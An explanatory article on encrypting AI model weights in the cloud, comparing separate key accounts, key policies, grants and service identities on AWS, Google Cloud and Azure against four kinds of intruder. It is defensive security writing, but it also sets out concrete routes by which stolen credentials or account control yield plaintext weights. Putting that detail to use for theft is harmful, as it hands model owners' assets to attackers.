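# Separate Key Accounts and External Key Stores for Encrypting AI Model Weights

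## Model weights in cloud storage and how their encryption works

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large model can have trillions of them, and together with the architecture (the fixed structure that the numbers fill) they determine what the model does with any input. Companies that build or serve such models often keep the weights as files in a public cloud, on storage and machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure. All three providers encrypt stored files, and customers can keep the encryption keys in the same account as the files, in a different account, in tamper-resistant hardware or, on some clouds, with a key manager outside the provider. Customers who move the keys away from the files usually hope to limit the damage if somebody breaks into the account that holds the files, but whether it does depends on the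 details of cloud encryption.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its owner. A company that sells access to a closed model over the internet can log requests, filter them and block abusers, but only on its own servers, which a thief with the files never contacts. A stolen copy keeps the refusals that the company trained into the model, though further training can weaken or remove them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, lists only two other things a thief needs, which are computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power to run the model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. Rebuilding the model from scratch would take the training data, the algorithms and the computing power of the original training run,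 at a reported cost of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Someone who has a model's weights needs little besides hardware to run it. The download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI gives away, lists the commands for running it. One installs a free serving program, and the next starts a server with the model on it. The hardware is harder to get, since a model of that size needs far more memory than any home computer has, but a thief with money can rent it. The model's owner can't undo a leak. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

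The size of the weight files depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one. At 16 bits per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes (TB), and at 4 bits they take up 1.4 TB. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives 1.56 TB for an earlier Moonshot model with the same number of parameters, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The example here is a company with 2 TB of weights, split into 400 files of 5 gigabytes (GB) each.

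RAND considers the size of model weights an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a small one. Weights are also easier to protect than know-how, because they form a single digital artifact that a company can encrypt. A brief conversation can give away a training technique, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

### Accounts, principals, roles and policies

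An account is the unit of ownership and permission in a cloud, and every file, server and key belongs to one. AWS calls this unit an account, Google Cloud a project, and Azure a subscription. Controlling one account gives no rights in a second unless someone with authority over the second account, or over the whole organisation, has granted them.

A principal is an identity that can make requests to the cloud, whether it belongs to a person, a program, or one of the provider's own services. The identities of the provider's services matter a good deal for encryption. On Google Cloud, for example, the storage service acts in each project through its own identity, called a "service agent".

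The meaning of "role" depends on the cloud provider. On AWS, a role is a principal, an identity with its own permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. On Google Cloud and Azure, a role is a named set of permissions, such as "may encrypt and decrypt with this key", which an administrator assigns to a principal.

A policy is a set of rules that defines which principals may take which actions on which resources. The cloud provider checks the relevant policies on every request. Some policies are attached to a principal and others to a resource, and a key can have its own policy.

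The company in the example has three accounts. Its storage account holds the 400 encrypted files. (Here "storage account" means a whole cloud account, not an "Azure storage account", which is a Microsoft storage product inside a subscription.) Its key account holds encryption keys and no weights. Its inference account runs the servers that load the weights and answer customers' requests. Many companies use a single account for all three purposes, and the case for separate accounts depends on what an intruder in one could do to the others.

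### Envelope encryption

Cloud providers encrypt files with two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a root key encrypts only the data key. The root key stays inside a key management service (KMS), a cloud service that holds root keys and uses them on request. Vendors also call the root key a "KMS key" or a "key encryption key". The scheme is usually called envelope encryption, a name AWS explains by describing an envelope that contains both the encrypted data and the encrypted data key.

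In the example, a program that writes one of the 400 files goes through these steps:

1. The program asks the KMS for a new data key and names the root key that is to protect it. On AWS the request is called GenerateDataKey.
2. The KMS checks that the calling principal may use that root key. It then generates 256 random bits, encrypts a copy of them under the root key, and returns both the plaintext (unencrypted) data key and the encrypted copy.
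3. The program encrypts the 5 GB file with the plaintext data key. This happens outside the KMS.
4. The program erases the plaintext data key from memory and stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file.

Reading reverses the process:

1. The program fetches the encrypted file and the encrypted data key.
2. It sends the encrypted data key, which is a few hundred bytes at most, to the KMS and asks for decryption. Engineers call this unwrapping the key.
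3. The KMS checks the principal's permission again, decrypts the data key with the root key, and returns it in plaintext.
4. The program decrypts the file and erases the data key.

Write $W_i$ for the $i$-th file, $k_i$ for its data key and $R$ for the root key. The storage account then holds 400 pairs

$$E_{k_i}(W_i), \quad E_R(k_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 400,$$

where $E_k(x)$ means "$x$ encrypted under $k$". The root key $R$ appears only in the second half of each pair and never touches the weights. All it protects is 400 data keys of 32 bytes, or 12,800 bytes in total, and those 12,800 bytes protect 2 TB. The arrangement is practical because the root key can stay in one closely guarded place while machines elsewhere do the heavy work of encrypting terabytes.

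AWS's *Generate data keys* explains that the KMS does not store or track data keys and cannot encrypt data with them. The program that receives a data key is responsible for erasing the plaintext copy. That program can be in a different account from the root key, because AWS accepts cross-account requests for data keys if the caller has permission and gives the root key's full identifier. A separate key account is therefore an ordinary configuration.

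In Google Cloud's internal version, the storage system generates the data key itself and sends it to the key service only for wrapping. According to Google Cloud, the system also splits data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and gives each chunk its own key, so the 400 files might have more than 400 data keys there. One key per file is therefore a simplification, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

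A thief would have to search about $10^{77}$ possibilities to guess a 256-bit data key, and a correct guess would open only one of the 400 files, because each data key's bytes are random and unrelated to the root key, according to AWS's *GenerateDataKey*. Stealing the root key would also be hard. AWS keeps its root keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use keys without releasing them in plaintext. Google keeps its default root keys in a service called Keystore, where a further chain of keys protects them. The last key in the chain exists only in the memory of a limited number of dedicated machines, apart from a backup on hardware in physical safes.

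A thief can open the files with 400 successful requests to unwrap a data key, without breaking the cipher or extracting the root key. If the thief can send the requests as a principal with permission, or get a permitted program to send them, the KMS responds as it would to the company's own servers. At a quarter of a second each, one after another, the requests would take 100 seconds, while copying 2 TB over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. The strength of the encryption therefore depends on the rules about who may have a data key unwrapped, and on how well the company guards the principals those rules allow.

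### Server-side and client-side encryption

The steps above leave open whose program does the encrypting, and this makes a large difference to a thief.

With server-side encryption, the company uploads plain weights over a protected connection, and the storage service obtains a data key, encrypts the file and stores it. When somebody asks to read the file, the service has the data key unwrapped, decrypts the file and sends back plaintext. The reader never handles a key and may not know that one exists. An intruder therefore doesn't need to unwrap any keys, because ordinary read requests for the 400 files cause the storage service to send the unwrapping requests to the KMS. The KMS may receive fewer than 400 requests, since Amazon's storage service, S3, can keep data keys in memory for a few minutes under a setting called bucket keys.

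With client-side encryption, the company's own program encrypts each file before upload, so the storage service holds only ciphertext (encrypted data) and returns ciphertext to anybody who reads the file. A thief who can read all 400 files gets 2 TB of ciphertext and 400 encrypted data keys, and must still get the KMS to unwrap the keys. However, every program that loads the weights must contain the decryption step and have permission to use the root key.

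Client-side and server-side encryption both use envelope encryption, and both can use the same KMS. AWS's *generate-data-key* describes the data key as being for client-side encryption, but AWS's storage services also request data keys from the KMS for server-side encryption. Google Cloud also supports client-side encryption with keys from its KMS and offers several server-side options.

By default, cloud customers get server-side encryption at rest, which protects data stored on a disk or backup medium. Google encrypts all customer content this way, first at the level of the storage system and then again on the storage device with a separate key. The root keys belong to Google, and one of them may cover the data of many customers. This encryption protects very well against physical theft. Someone who stole a disk from a data centre would have ciphertext, and to reconstruct a customer's files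 they would need every chunk of those files, wherever Google's systems had stored it, and the key to each chunk. Lost backups and discarded drives are protected in the same way.

Default encryption does not stop an authorised request from reading the data. When a request for a chunk arrives, the storage system verifies that the job making the request may read the chunk, and Keystore verifies that the storage system may use the root key. If both checks pass, the storage system returns the data in plaintext. Both checks are based on permissions, so someone using a stolen credential with the right permissions passes as easily as its owner. A company's weights can therefore be encrypted at rest and still be downloadable by anyone who has one leaked password.

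Customers who want more control can replace the provider's root key with one they manage. They can then set rules for the key, disable it, and put it in another account. But this is still server-side encryption, as Google Cloud says of its own version, and reading a file works much the same way. The service agent unwraps the data key, so the reader needs no permission on the customer's key.

### Four attackers

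How much protection each of these arrangements gives depends on what the attacker can access. Four kinds of access cover most cases, and two break-ins at Fireworks AI in October 2026 correspond to some of them. Fireworks runs AI models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers.

A reader intruder has only a stolen credential that can read stored objects. On October 6, Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials, and several customers then traced their own incidents to the company. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, reports in *An update on our recent security incident* that the attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, adds that the key opened a storage bucket with records of coding sessions. Similarly, the attacker used valid credentials to read driver's licence data from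 a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, without triggering Uber's alerts. Server-side encryption does not prevent such reads, because the storage service returns readable files to anyone whose credential passes the permission checks. The losses also included partial model weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes Fireworks' finding that, for a limited set of accounts, the break-in had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

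An administrator intruder has full control of the storage account but no rights in any other. In the example, this attacker can read and copy all 400 encrypted files, create new principals, rewrite the storage account's policies, change its encryption settings and start servers there. The attacker cannot log in to the key account or edit the rules for that account's keys. A separate key account seems designed for this case, where the difference between server-side and client-side encryption matters most.

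A workload intruder runs code on a server that legitimately loads the weights, such as a server in the example's inference account. That server needs the plaintext weights to do its job. One defence is attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of which software a machine is running. A key service can require this evidence before it releases a data key. The second Fireworks break-in came fairly close to this position. On October 24 an attacker reached the company's development machines and ran what a company notice called "an unauthorized workload" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The match is loose because these machines were for research and development, and Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses but no complete set of weights.

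A provider insider is an attacker who acts through the cloud provider. This can be a corrupt employee, an outsider who has taken over the provider's systems, or a government that orders the provider to hand over data. The October 24 attacker partly fits this category because they came in through a cloud company that hosted the Fireworks machines. Default encryption gives the customer little independent protection against such attackers because the provider holds both the files and the root keys, and the customer relies on the provider's internal controls. States are a serious part of the threat. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers, a much larger undertaking than moving a key.

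The company with 400 files could keep the root key outside the storage account, whether in the key account, in an HSM or outside the provider. Whether this stops an attacker who is already inside the storage account from reading the weights depends on whose permission the storage service checks before it decrypts, where decrypted copies exist, and who can change the rules for the key.

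## Keeping keys in a separate account

To read the company's 400 files, a principal needs permission to fetch them and permission to use the key that unwraps their data keys. Whoever writes that key's policy decides who can use it. If the files and the key are in one account, its administrators can usually get both permissions and control of the policy. If the key is in a separate account, the company can divide these powers among different people, so that the storage account's administrators have no control over the key.

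### Storing files, using the key and managing the key

In the example, the storage account's administrators decide who may read and write the files. The key's users may use it to wrap and unwrap data keys. The key's managers create it, write its policy, and can disable or delete it. Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* calls for a strict distinction between "key managers" and "key users", so that no single principal can complete a malicious action alone. AWS's *Default key policy* makes the same distinction between key administrators and key users.

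A company can divide these powers inside a single account. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* walks through an example with three roles. One role manages a storage bucket (a named container for files in S3), another manages the key, and a third, attached to a server, reads and writes encrypted files but manages nothing. In the example, removing the server's role from the key policy makes both uploads and downloads fail with an "access denied" error, even though every storage permission stays the same. A read from S3 either returns decrypted data or fails, so a role that can't use the key doesn't receive the ciphertext instead.

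The walkthrough's argument for the split is that a mistake by one team doesn't expose the data, and its own sample code contains such a mistake. The policy for the bucket's administrator is supposed to block that role from reading files, but the blocking rule covers only the bucket itself, and S3 treats the files in a bucket as separate resources. The administrator could therefore request the files, and the request would fail only because the role lacks permission on the key.

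Three roles in one account are a weaker defence against whoever runs the account. In the walkthrough, an administrator identity with broad rights creates all three roles and can change them later. AWS notes that if the key is in a second account, even the most privileged user in the account that reads the data cannot edit the key's policy.

### How AWS checks a request from another account

According to AWS's *KMS key access and permissions*, no principal on AWS has automatic access to a key. Within one account, the key policy alone can give access. A request from another account needs permission from both the key policy, in the account that owns the key, and an IAM policy attached to the calling principal, in the caller's account. (IAM, or Identity and Access Management, is AWS's permission system.) The key policy sets the range of possible access, and the IAM policy grants some or all of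 it, according to AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* (2026).

The example has three accounts, so the storage account has a say too. Suppose that the files use S3's server-side encryption with a root key in the key account. A server in the inference account then reads one file as follows:

1. The server takes on a role, here called WeightLoader, and asks S3 for the file.
2. S3 checks that WeightLoader's IAM policy allows it to read the file. Because the role and the bucket are in different accounts, the bucket's own policy must allow it too.
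3. S3 sends the file's encrypted data key to the KMS for unwrapping. On AWS the request counts as WeightLoader's, which is not how every cloud does it.
4. The KMS checks that the key policy lets WeightLoader decrypt, and that WeightLoader's IAM policy does as well.
5. The KMS returns the data key to S3, which decrypts the file and sends it to the server.

With client-side encryption, the server would fetch ciphertext and call the KMS itself, and the checks in step 4 would be the same.

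This key policy lets WeightLoader decrypt and gives nothing to the storage account:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "CustodianManagesKey",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/KeyCustodian"},
      "Action": ["kms:DescribeKey", "kms:GetKeyPolicy",
                 "kms:PutKeyPolicy", "kms:EnableKey", "kms:DisableKey"],
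      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "InferenceRoleDecrypts",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::333333333333:role/WeightLoader"},
      "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The twelve-digit numbers identify accounts. The key account is 111111111111 and the inference account is 333333333333. The storage account, 222222222222, doesn't appear in the policy. In a key policy, the asterisk after "Resource" refers only to the key the policy is attached to.

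An administrator of the storage account could write an IAM policy that lets every user there decrypt with this key, but it would have no effect because the key policy doesn't allow it. The administrator also couldn't manage the key from outside, because AWS accepts only certain operations across accounts. In AWS's example, a key policy lets a user in another account schedule the key's deletion, but that user's attempts still fail.

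The KMS also logs each cross-account use of the key in both the caller's account and the key's account. If an intruder takes control of the caller's account and tampers with its logs, the key account's copy remains intact.

The sample policy is enough for reading weights but not for storing new ones. Uploading a file under this kind of encryption requires permission to generate data keys. AWS suggests giving some programs that permission without the right to decrypt, so that they can write data they cannot read. But programs normally upload files as large as 5 GB in parts, and AWS's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* explains that S3 has to decrypt the parts before joining them. The uploading role therefore needs permission to decrypt as well. If that role is in the storage account, the key policy has to let a principal in that account decrypt, which defeats the purpose of the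 sample policy. The company can avoid this by uploading from another account, such as the one where it trains its models. It could also encrypt the files before upload, so that S3 has nothing to decrypt and a role without permission to decrypt can upload them.

### Naming a whole account

Many real key policies are looser than the sample. To share a key with another account, a company can put the account itself in the policy, which for the storage account would look like this:

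```json
"Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:root"}
```

In this entry, "root" refers to the whole account, not just its root user. The entry lets the account's administrators grant the listed permissions to any user or role there without asking the key's managers, who may never learn which principals have access. An intruder with administrator rights in the storage account could create a role, attach a policy that allows decryption, and read the weights.

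It's easy to give an entire outside account access to a key by accident. If someone enters an account number in the AWS console's field for adding other accounts as key users, the console writes one statement that lets the whole account encrypt, decrypt and generate data keys, and another that lets it create certain grants. A worse mistake is to use an asterisk as the principal with no conditions, which lets any identity in any AWS account use the key if that account's administrators allow the call.

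AWS notes that listing individual roles limits the access that the other account's administrators can grant, but takes more work because adding a user means changing policies in two accounts. Those administrators still control the role, and can usually change who may assume it or which programs run under it. A key policy that names one role in the storage account therefore protects against careless sharing much better than against a hostile administrator. The same is true of WeightLoader and the inference account's administrators. The company has to accept that risk for its inference servers, but it can leave the storage account out of the policy.

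### Why editing the policy amounts to decrypting

KeyCustodian, the managing role in the sample, has no permission to decrypt, but it can give itself that permission. It can use PutKeyPolicy to replace the policy with a version that lists KeyCustodian as a user, then ask the KMS to unwrap a data key. AWS warns that key administrators can give themselves and others permissions that the policy doesn't contain. If a company uses tags or aliases (alternative names for a key) to control access, anyone who can change those has a similar power.

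One countermeasure is to attach an explicit "Deny" statement to the managing role, because in AWS policies a Deny overrides any "Allow". The key manager in AWS's walkthrough has a Deny on encrypting and decrypting, so that role can't decrypt even if the key policy allows it. The role can still authorise another role, though, so a dishonest manager could decrypt with the help of one accomplice or by using a second login.

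More people may also be able to edit the policy than it seems. When a program creates a key without supplying a policy, AWS applies a default with a single statement that gives the key's own account full control. Any IAM administrator of that account can then grant any permission on the key, including decryption. The sample policy omits this statement, so only KeyCustodian can manage the key. But if somebody deletes the KeyCustodian role, the company has to ask AWS Support to restore access. As a compromise, AWS describes a condition that keeps full control for the account's root user but stops other administrators from delegating it.

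A key manager who can decrypt doesn't necessarily have access to the weights. KeyCustodian has no permission to read the bucket, and unwrapped data keys are useless without the 2 TB of encrypted weights stored there. In Google Cloud's version, a security team administers the keys but has no access to the projects that hold the data. An attacker would then have to compromise people or credentials on both sides to steal the weights.

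### Grants

A grant can give access to an AWS key separately from the key policy. It applies to one key and one principal, which can be in another account. It can allow operations such as decryption but cannot forbid any. Grants suit temporary jobs because a program can create one, use it and delete it without changing the key policy.

AWS's own services rely heavily on grants. When a server attaches an encrypted disk, for instance, the disk service needs a grant to use the disk's key. In another AWS example, a database service receives a grant to encrypt and decrypt with a customer's key, but only for the one database whose identifier is written into the grant. If the inference servers keep copies of the weights on encrypted disks whose root key is in the key account, that key needs similar grants.

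The risk with grants is in the permission to create them. A principal who gets that permission from a policy can grant decryption without having it, even to an identity in a different account or organisation. A principal who gets it from a grant can only pass on what that grant allowed. AWS compares the permission's security implications to those of permission to set the key policy. A recipient in another account also needs a matching IAM policy there, but that account's administrators can write one. Creating a grant doesn't change the key policy, so an auditor has to list the key's grants as well as read the policy.

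Deleting a grant normally takes effect within seconds, but the change can take several minutes to spread through the KMS. In that time, a thief could use the revoked grant to unwrap all 400 data keys.

The sample policy gives nobody permission to create grants. If a company needs grants for AWS services, it can add a condition that allows a grant only when one of those services creates it on the user's behalf. The console includes this condition by default.

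### Conditions that tie a key to one service or one bucket

AWS key policies can also restrict the circumstances of a request. The company could add this to the statement for WeightLoader:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "kms:ViaService": "s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com"
  },
  "StringLike": {
    "kms:EncryptionContext:aws:s3:arn": [
      "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights",
      "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/*"
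    ]
  }
}
```

The first condition allows the key to work only when S3, in one region, makes the request on WeightLoader's behalf. A program that takes on the role and calls the KMS directly gets an error, so nobody can use the role to collect 400 plaintext data keys for later use. They have to download each file through S3, where the bucket's policy also applies. The condition can't be used with client-side encryption, because the program then has to call the KMS itself.

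The second condition depends on the encryption context, a set of labels that a program supplies when it encrypts data. The labels aren't secret, but decryption fails unless the caller supplies exactly the same ones. S3 uses the file's identifier as the label, or the bucket's identifier when bucket keys are on, which is why the sample lists both patterns. With this condition, WeightLoader can use the key only for files in one bucket. This matters when one key serves several buckets, but adds little if the key protects only that bucket.

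A third condition checks the caller's account. A company could add a Deny for every request from the storage account. The Deny would be redundant at first, since the storage account has no permissions on the key, but it would override any access granted by mistake later. According to AWS's list of conditions, a Deny in a key policy takes precedence over all grants and every policy that allows access. The Deny would also block legitimate jobs that run under the storage account's own roles, such as copying the files to a second region.

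Conditions are easy to get wrong. AWS's documentation once included sample policies that combined the encryption context condition with an operator called ForAllValues. This combination accepts requests with no encryption context, though it looks strict. AWS later corrected the samples, asked customers to review their policies, and made KMS reject new policies with this error. Even correct conditions only limit how a permitted principal may use the key, so a thief who has taken over WeightLoader and reads files from the right bucket through S3 satisfies all of the conditions above.

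### Rules for the whole organisation

A key's managers can change or remove the rules in its policy. Large customers therefore set some rules at a higher level, where the administrators of individual accounts cannot change them. On AWS, these rules are service control policies, which limit what principals in the accounts below may do. AWS's *Workloads OU* recommends grouping similar accounts into organisational units because such controls are easier to apply to a unit. A company could forbid everyone in the storage account to decrypt with the weights' key, and an intruder with full control of that account couldn't lift the ban.

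Google Cloud has deny policies, which block particular permissions even for principals whose roles include them. When a company sets one on a folder or on the whole organisation, more permissive rules lower down cannot override it. Google suggests using these policies to deny encryption and decryption either to everyone except service accounts (identities for programs) or to key managers. Google's Security Command Center can alert the company when any principal, including a project owner or one of Google's own service accounts, has both administrative and cryptographic permissions on the same key.

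These rules give final control to the organisation's top-level administrators. Somebody who takes over their accounts can relax the rules, which makes the separate accounts within the organisation much less of an obstacle.

### Key projects on Google Cloud

The Google Cloud equivalent of a key account is a dedicated key project, which typically holds keys for many applications. The alternative is to store each key in the same project as the data. Google treats where keys are stored and who manages them as separate choices, and gives advice on all four combinations. The table summarises Google's comparison.

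| Who manages the keys | Keys in a dedicated project | Keys in the data's project |
|---|---|---|
| A central security team | Suits organisations whose regulators require isolation between projects. Complex to set up, and slow for developers without good automation. | Suits organisations that want central oversight and fast development. Easy to set up. |
| The application teams | Not recommended. Permissions across projects defeat the purpose of delegating. | Suits fast-moving, decentralised organisations. Very easy to set up. |

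Google recommends a dedicated project mainly to organisations whose regulators require one. In its comparison, Google weighs compliance against developers' time and doesn't consider theft from the storage project. Much of the work it describes also comes from managing many keys. An organisation with hundreds of applications, each with several keys, needs software to create projects and permissions automatically, but a company protecting one set of weights has perhaps one key and two or three principals that use it. A few people can set up that project and its permissions by hand and check them line by line.

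Google's Autokey feature automates some of this work. According to Google Cloud's *Autokey overview*, a developer creating a bucket requests a key, and Autokey creates it in the chosen project. Autokey then gives the storage service's own identity permission to encrypt and decrypt with the key. The developer gets no permission on the key, and key administrators get no permission to decrypt. This separation between managing and using a key doesn't depend on a separate project, because Autokey can also store keys in the same project as the data. If the company uses a dedicated key project, Autokey relies on a service identity in that project that can create keys and change who may use them. The company has to guard that identity as closely as a human key manager's.

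### Subscriptions and tenants on Azure

On Azure, keys are stored in a key vault, which a company can put in a different subscription from the weights. Administrators control access by assigning roles, since Azure has no direct counterpart to AWS's key policy. One role lets a person create the vault, another lets a person create keys in it, and a third lets a service encrypt and decrypt with those keys. Assigning the third role requires the User Access Administrator role, which is the closest match to the right to edit an AWS key policy.

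Two subscriptions can still have the same people at the top. Azure subscriptions belong to a tenant, an organisation's directory of users and other identities, and someone who takes over the tenant's administration threatens every subscription in it. A company can go further and keep the vault in a second tenant, with separate administrators and logins. Microsoft's *Configure cross-tenant customer-managed keys for a new storage account* sets out the procedure. Microsoft designed it for software vendors whose customers want to hold their own keys, but an AI company could play both parts:

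1. In the storage tenant, the company registers an application that other tenants can admit. It also creates a managed identity, a login for programs, and allows it to act as the application.
2. In the key tenant, an administrator admits the application, creates the vault and the key, and gives the application permission to encrypt and decrypt.
3. An administrator in the storage tenant enters the key's address in the encryption settings of the Azure storage account that will hold the weights.

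The key tenant's administrators can now cut off access by disabling the key, and nobody in the storage tenant can edit the vault's permissions. But the storage tenant's administrators still control the encryption settings, and Microsoft states that they can switch back to Microsoft-managed keys at any time. An intruder with administrator access to the storage tenant may find it much easier to change that setting than to break into the key tenant.

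### The case for and against a central key account

AWS usually advises customers to keep keys in the same account as the data. *SEC08-BP01 Implement secure key management*, a page in AWS's collection of design advice, the Well-Architected Framework, tells customers with several accounts to keep each key in the account of the workload that uses it. It adds that a central account may fit better when many accounts share one key. AWS's reference design for security also keeps keys in the same account as the data, and relies on key policies to separate the people who manage keys from the roles that use them. According to AWS's *Key management*, AWS's tool for setting up large organisations puts some keys in every account and others in one core account.

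The fullest comparison is in AWS's (2025) guide to best practices. AWS says central keys reduce the risk that somebody deletes a key by accident or that a local administrator gains more access than intended, while local keys are easier to delegate to people who know what their own programs need. The guide lists questions to help customers choose, such as whether they have tools to manage permissions across many accounts, whether outside partners need the keys, and whether each business unit is responsible for its own data. AWS recommends starting with local keys unless the customer can state a need for central ones.

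An AI company has clear reasons to keep the keys for its model weights in a separate account. The weights are worth far more than most of what it stores, few programs ever need to decrypt them, and the company wants the people who manage storage to be unable to get the plaintext. AWS wrote its advice on where to keep keys for ordinary workloads, where the team that owns the data is also the right team to decide who reads it.

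Complexity is still a fair objection. Reading a file in the example depends on permissions in three accounts, and an error in any of them can stop the inference servers from loading the model. Engineers trying to end an outage may give a whole account access in the key policy and forget to remove it. AWS also requires the key to be in the same region as the bucket, so a company that serves its model from several regions has to manage several keys or copies of a key. Performance is less of a concern because AWS counts requests against the limits of the account that makes them, so a central key account doesn't become a bottleneck merely because many accounts use its keys.

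The more serious objection is that if a company moves all its keys into one account, that account's administrators can give themselves or others access to any of them, and one bad change there can cut off every application at once. Reusing keys in several places, which AWS's *FAQ* mentions as a way to reduce costs, makes this worse because one mistaken permission then exposes more data. But a company can set up a separate account for only the keys to the weights, with two or three managers who have no access to the files, and leave its other keys beside the data, as AWS recommends.

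## Whose permission unlocks the data: the reader's or the storage service's

The sample key policy for AWS lists WeightLoader, the role that reads the weights, and leaves out everyone in the storage account. This only helps if the KMS checks the reader's permission. With server-side encryption, the storage service, rather than the reader, requests the data key from the KMS, using either the reader's identity or its own. S3 uses the reader's identity, while the storage services of Google Cloud and Azure use their own. A separate key account therefore stops a thief who can read the storage but has no permission to use the key on AWS, but not on Google Cloud or Azure.

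Suppose the company has moved its root key to the key account. An attacker then steals a credential for StorageReader, an identity in the storage account that belongs to a tool for finding unused files. StorageReader has permission to read all 400 files, because granting access to every bucket was quicker than listing the ones the tool needed, but it has no permission on the root key. The attacker, a reader intruder, uses the credential to request one 5 GB file.

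### AWS: the reader's identity travels with the request

On AWS, the request goes like this:

1. The attacker, acting as StorageReader, asks S3 for the file.
2. S3 checks whether StorageReader may read the file. It may.
3. S3 sends the file's encrypted data key to the KMS for unwrapping, and passes on StorageReader's identity with the request.
4. The KMS looks for StorageReader in the key policy, doesn't find it, and refuses.
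5. S3 returns an "access denied" error. The attacker gets neither plaintext nor ciphertext.

The mechanism in step 3 is a forward access session. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) explains that the first service combines its own identity with the caller's identity, permissions and session attributes. The second service then checks the caller's permissions again. S3 can open a session only after a principal sends it a request that needs the second service. If the second service calls a third, the caller needs permission there too.

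If a server reaches S3 through a private network endpoint, the session passed to the KMS doesn't include the network the request came from. A key policy that denies every request from outside the company's network would block WeightLoader's own reads, unless it exempts requests that arrive through AWS services. The company can apply the network rule to the S3 request instead, for example in WeightLoader's IAM policy.

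The check in step 4 also depends on which key encrypted the file. S3's default encryption uses keys that S3 manages, so there is no key policy to keep StorageReader out. If an uploading program requests KMS encryption without specifying a key, and the bucket has no default key, S3 uses a key that AWS manages in the uploader's account. Using an alias can also select the wrong key. AWS warns that KMS looks up an alias in the requester's account, so a program in a training account that requests "weights-key" may get a local key with that name rather than the one in the key account. The company should give the key's full identifier, and it can have the bucket's policy reject uploads that use any other key.

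### Google Cloud: the service agent decrypts for every permitted reader

The same theft succeeds on Google Cloud:

1. The attacker, acting as StorageReader, asks Cloud Storage for the file.
2. Cloud Storage checks whether StorageReader may read the file. It may.
3. The storage project's service agent uses the root key in the key project to decrypt. Cloud KMS checks that the agent has permission on the key and that the key is enabled.
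4. Cloud Storage sends the attacker 5 GB of plaintext weights.

Google Cloud doesn't check StorageReader's permission on the key. Its overview of customer-managed keys states, "No additional requester access is required." A company can't make it check the reader's permission instead. On Google's community forum, irivai describes trying to make Cloud Storage rely on a custom identity's permission on the key. With the service agent's permissions deliberately cut to a minimum, the request failed with an instruction to authorise the Cloud Storage identity.

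Each project has one such agent for Cloud Storage. The key's managers authorise it with a command that takes the ID of the project storing the files, as Google Cloud's *Use customer-managed encryption keys* shows. From then on, Cloud Storage can use the agent's permission to decrypt the files for anyone allowed to read them, including people the storage project's administrators add later without needing the key managers' approval.

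They can still cut everyone off at once by disabling the key or removing the agent's permission, because Cloud Storage then can't decrypt the files. Somebody with the right storage permissions can still list or delete the files and read most of their metadata, because Google Cloud encrypts file names and most other metadata with its standard keys. Server-side encryption on S3 leaves most metadata unencrypted, though S3 does encrypt the file's checksum when it uses a KMS key. An attacker who can't decrypt the files might still learn from their names which model the bucket holds.

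### Azure: one key for the whole Azure storage account

Azure's version works much like Google's, with a managed identity in place of the service agent. An administrator of the key vault gives this identity permission to fetch the key's details and to wrap and unwrap with it. An administrator of the Azure storage account then sets up encryption with that key. When the attacker requests the file:

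1. Azure Storage checks whether StorageReader may read it. It may.
2. Azure Storage logs in to the key vault as the managed identity and has the account encryption key unwrapped.
3. The vault checks the managed identity's permission, which is in order.
4. Azure Storage decrypts the file and sends the attacker 5 GB of plaintext.

The procedure Microsoft describes doesn't check whether the reader has permission to use the key. It works the same way whether the key vault is in the same subscription or in another tenant, so even the strictest separation of keys and files on Azure doesn't stop a reader who lacks that permission.

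The account encryption key protects all the data in one Azure storage account, and the customer's root key wraps only that key, so in the example it would protect one key rather than 400. Disabling the root key blocks reads of every file in the account, and all users get the same "forbidden" error. Microsoft's *Encryption scopes in Azure Storage now generally available* introduced encryption scopes, which let a company assign different keys to different containers (Azure's equivalent of buckets) or single files. The company can then shut off one model's weights without blocking the rest, but Azure still doesn't check whether the reader has permission to use the key.

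### An administrator who grants itself read access

Now suppose the attacker is an administrator intruder, who has full control of the storage account but no rights elsewhere. The intruder creates a new identity and gives it permission to read the 400 files.

On AWS, the attacker can also write an IAM policy that lets the new role decrypt with the company's key. S3 accepts the read request and passes the new role's identity to the KMS, which denies the decryption because the key policy lists only WeightLoader. The attempt would succeed if the key policy let the whole storage account use the key.

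On Google Cloud and Azure, the attacker needs no permission on the key. Once the new identity can read the files, the service agent or the managed identity decrypts them as it would for any other reader. The attacker never contacts the key account, and the people who manage that account see only that the storage service is using the key in what looks like the ordinary way.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
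|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permission on the root key counts | The reader's | The service agent of the storage project | The managed identity of the Azure storage account |
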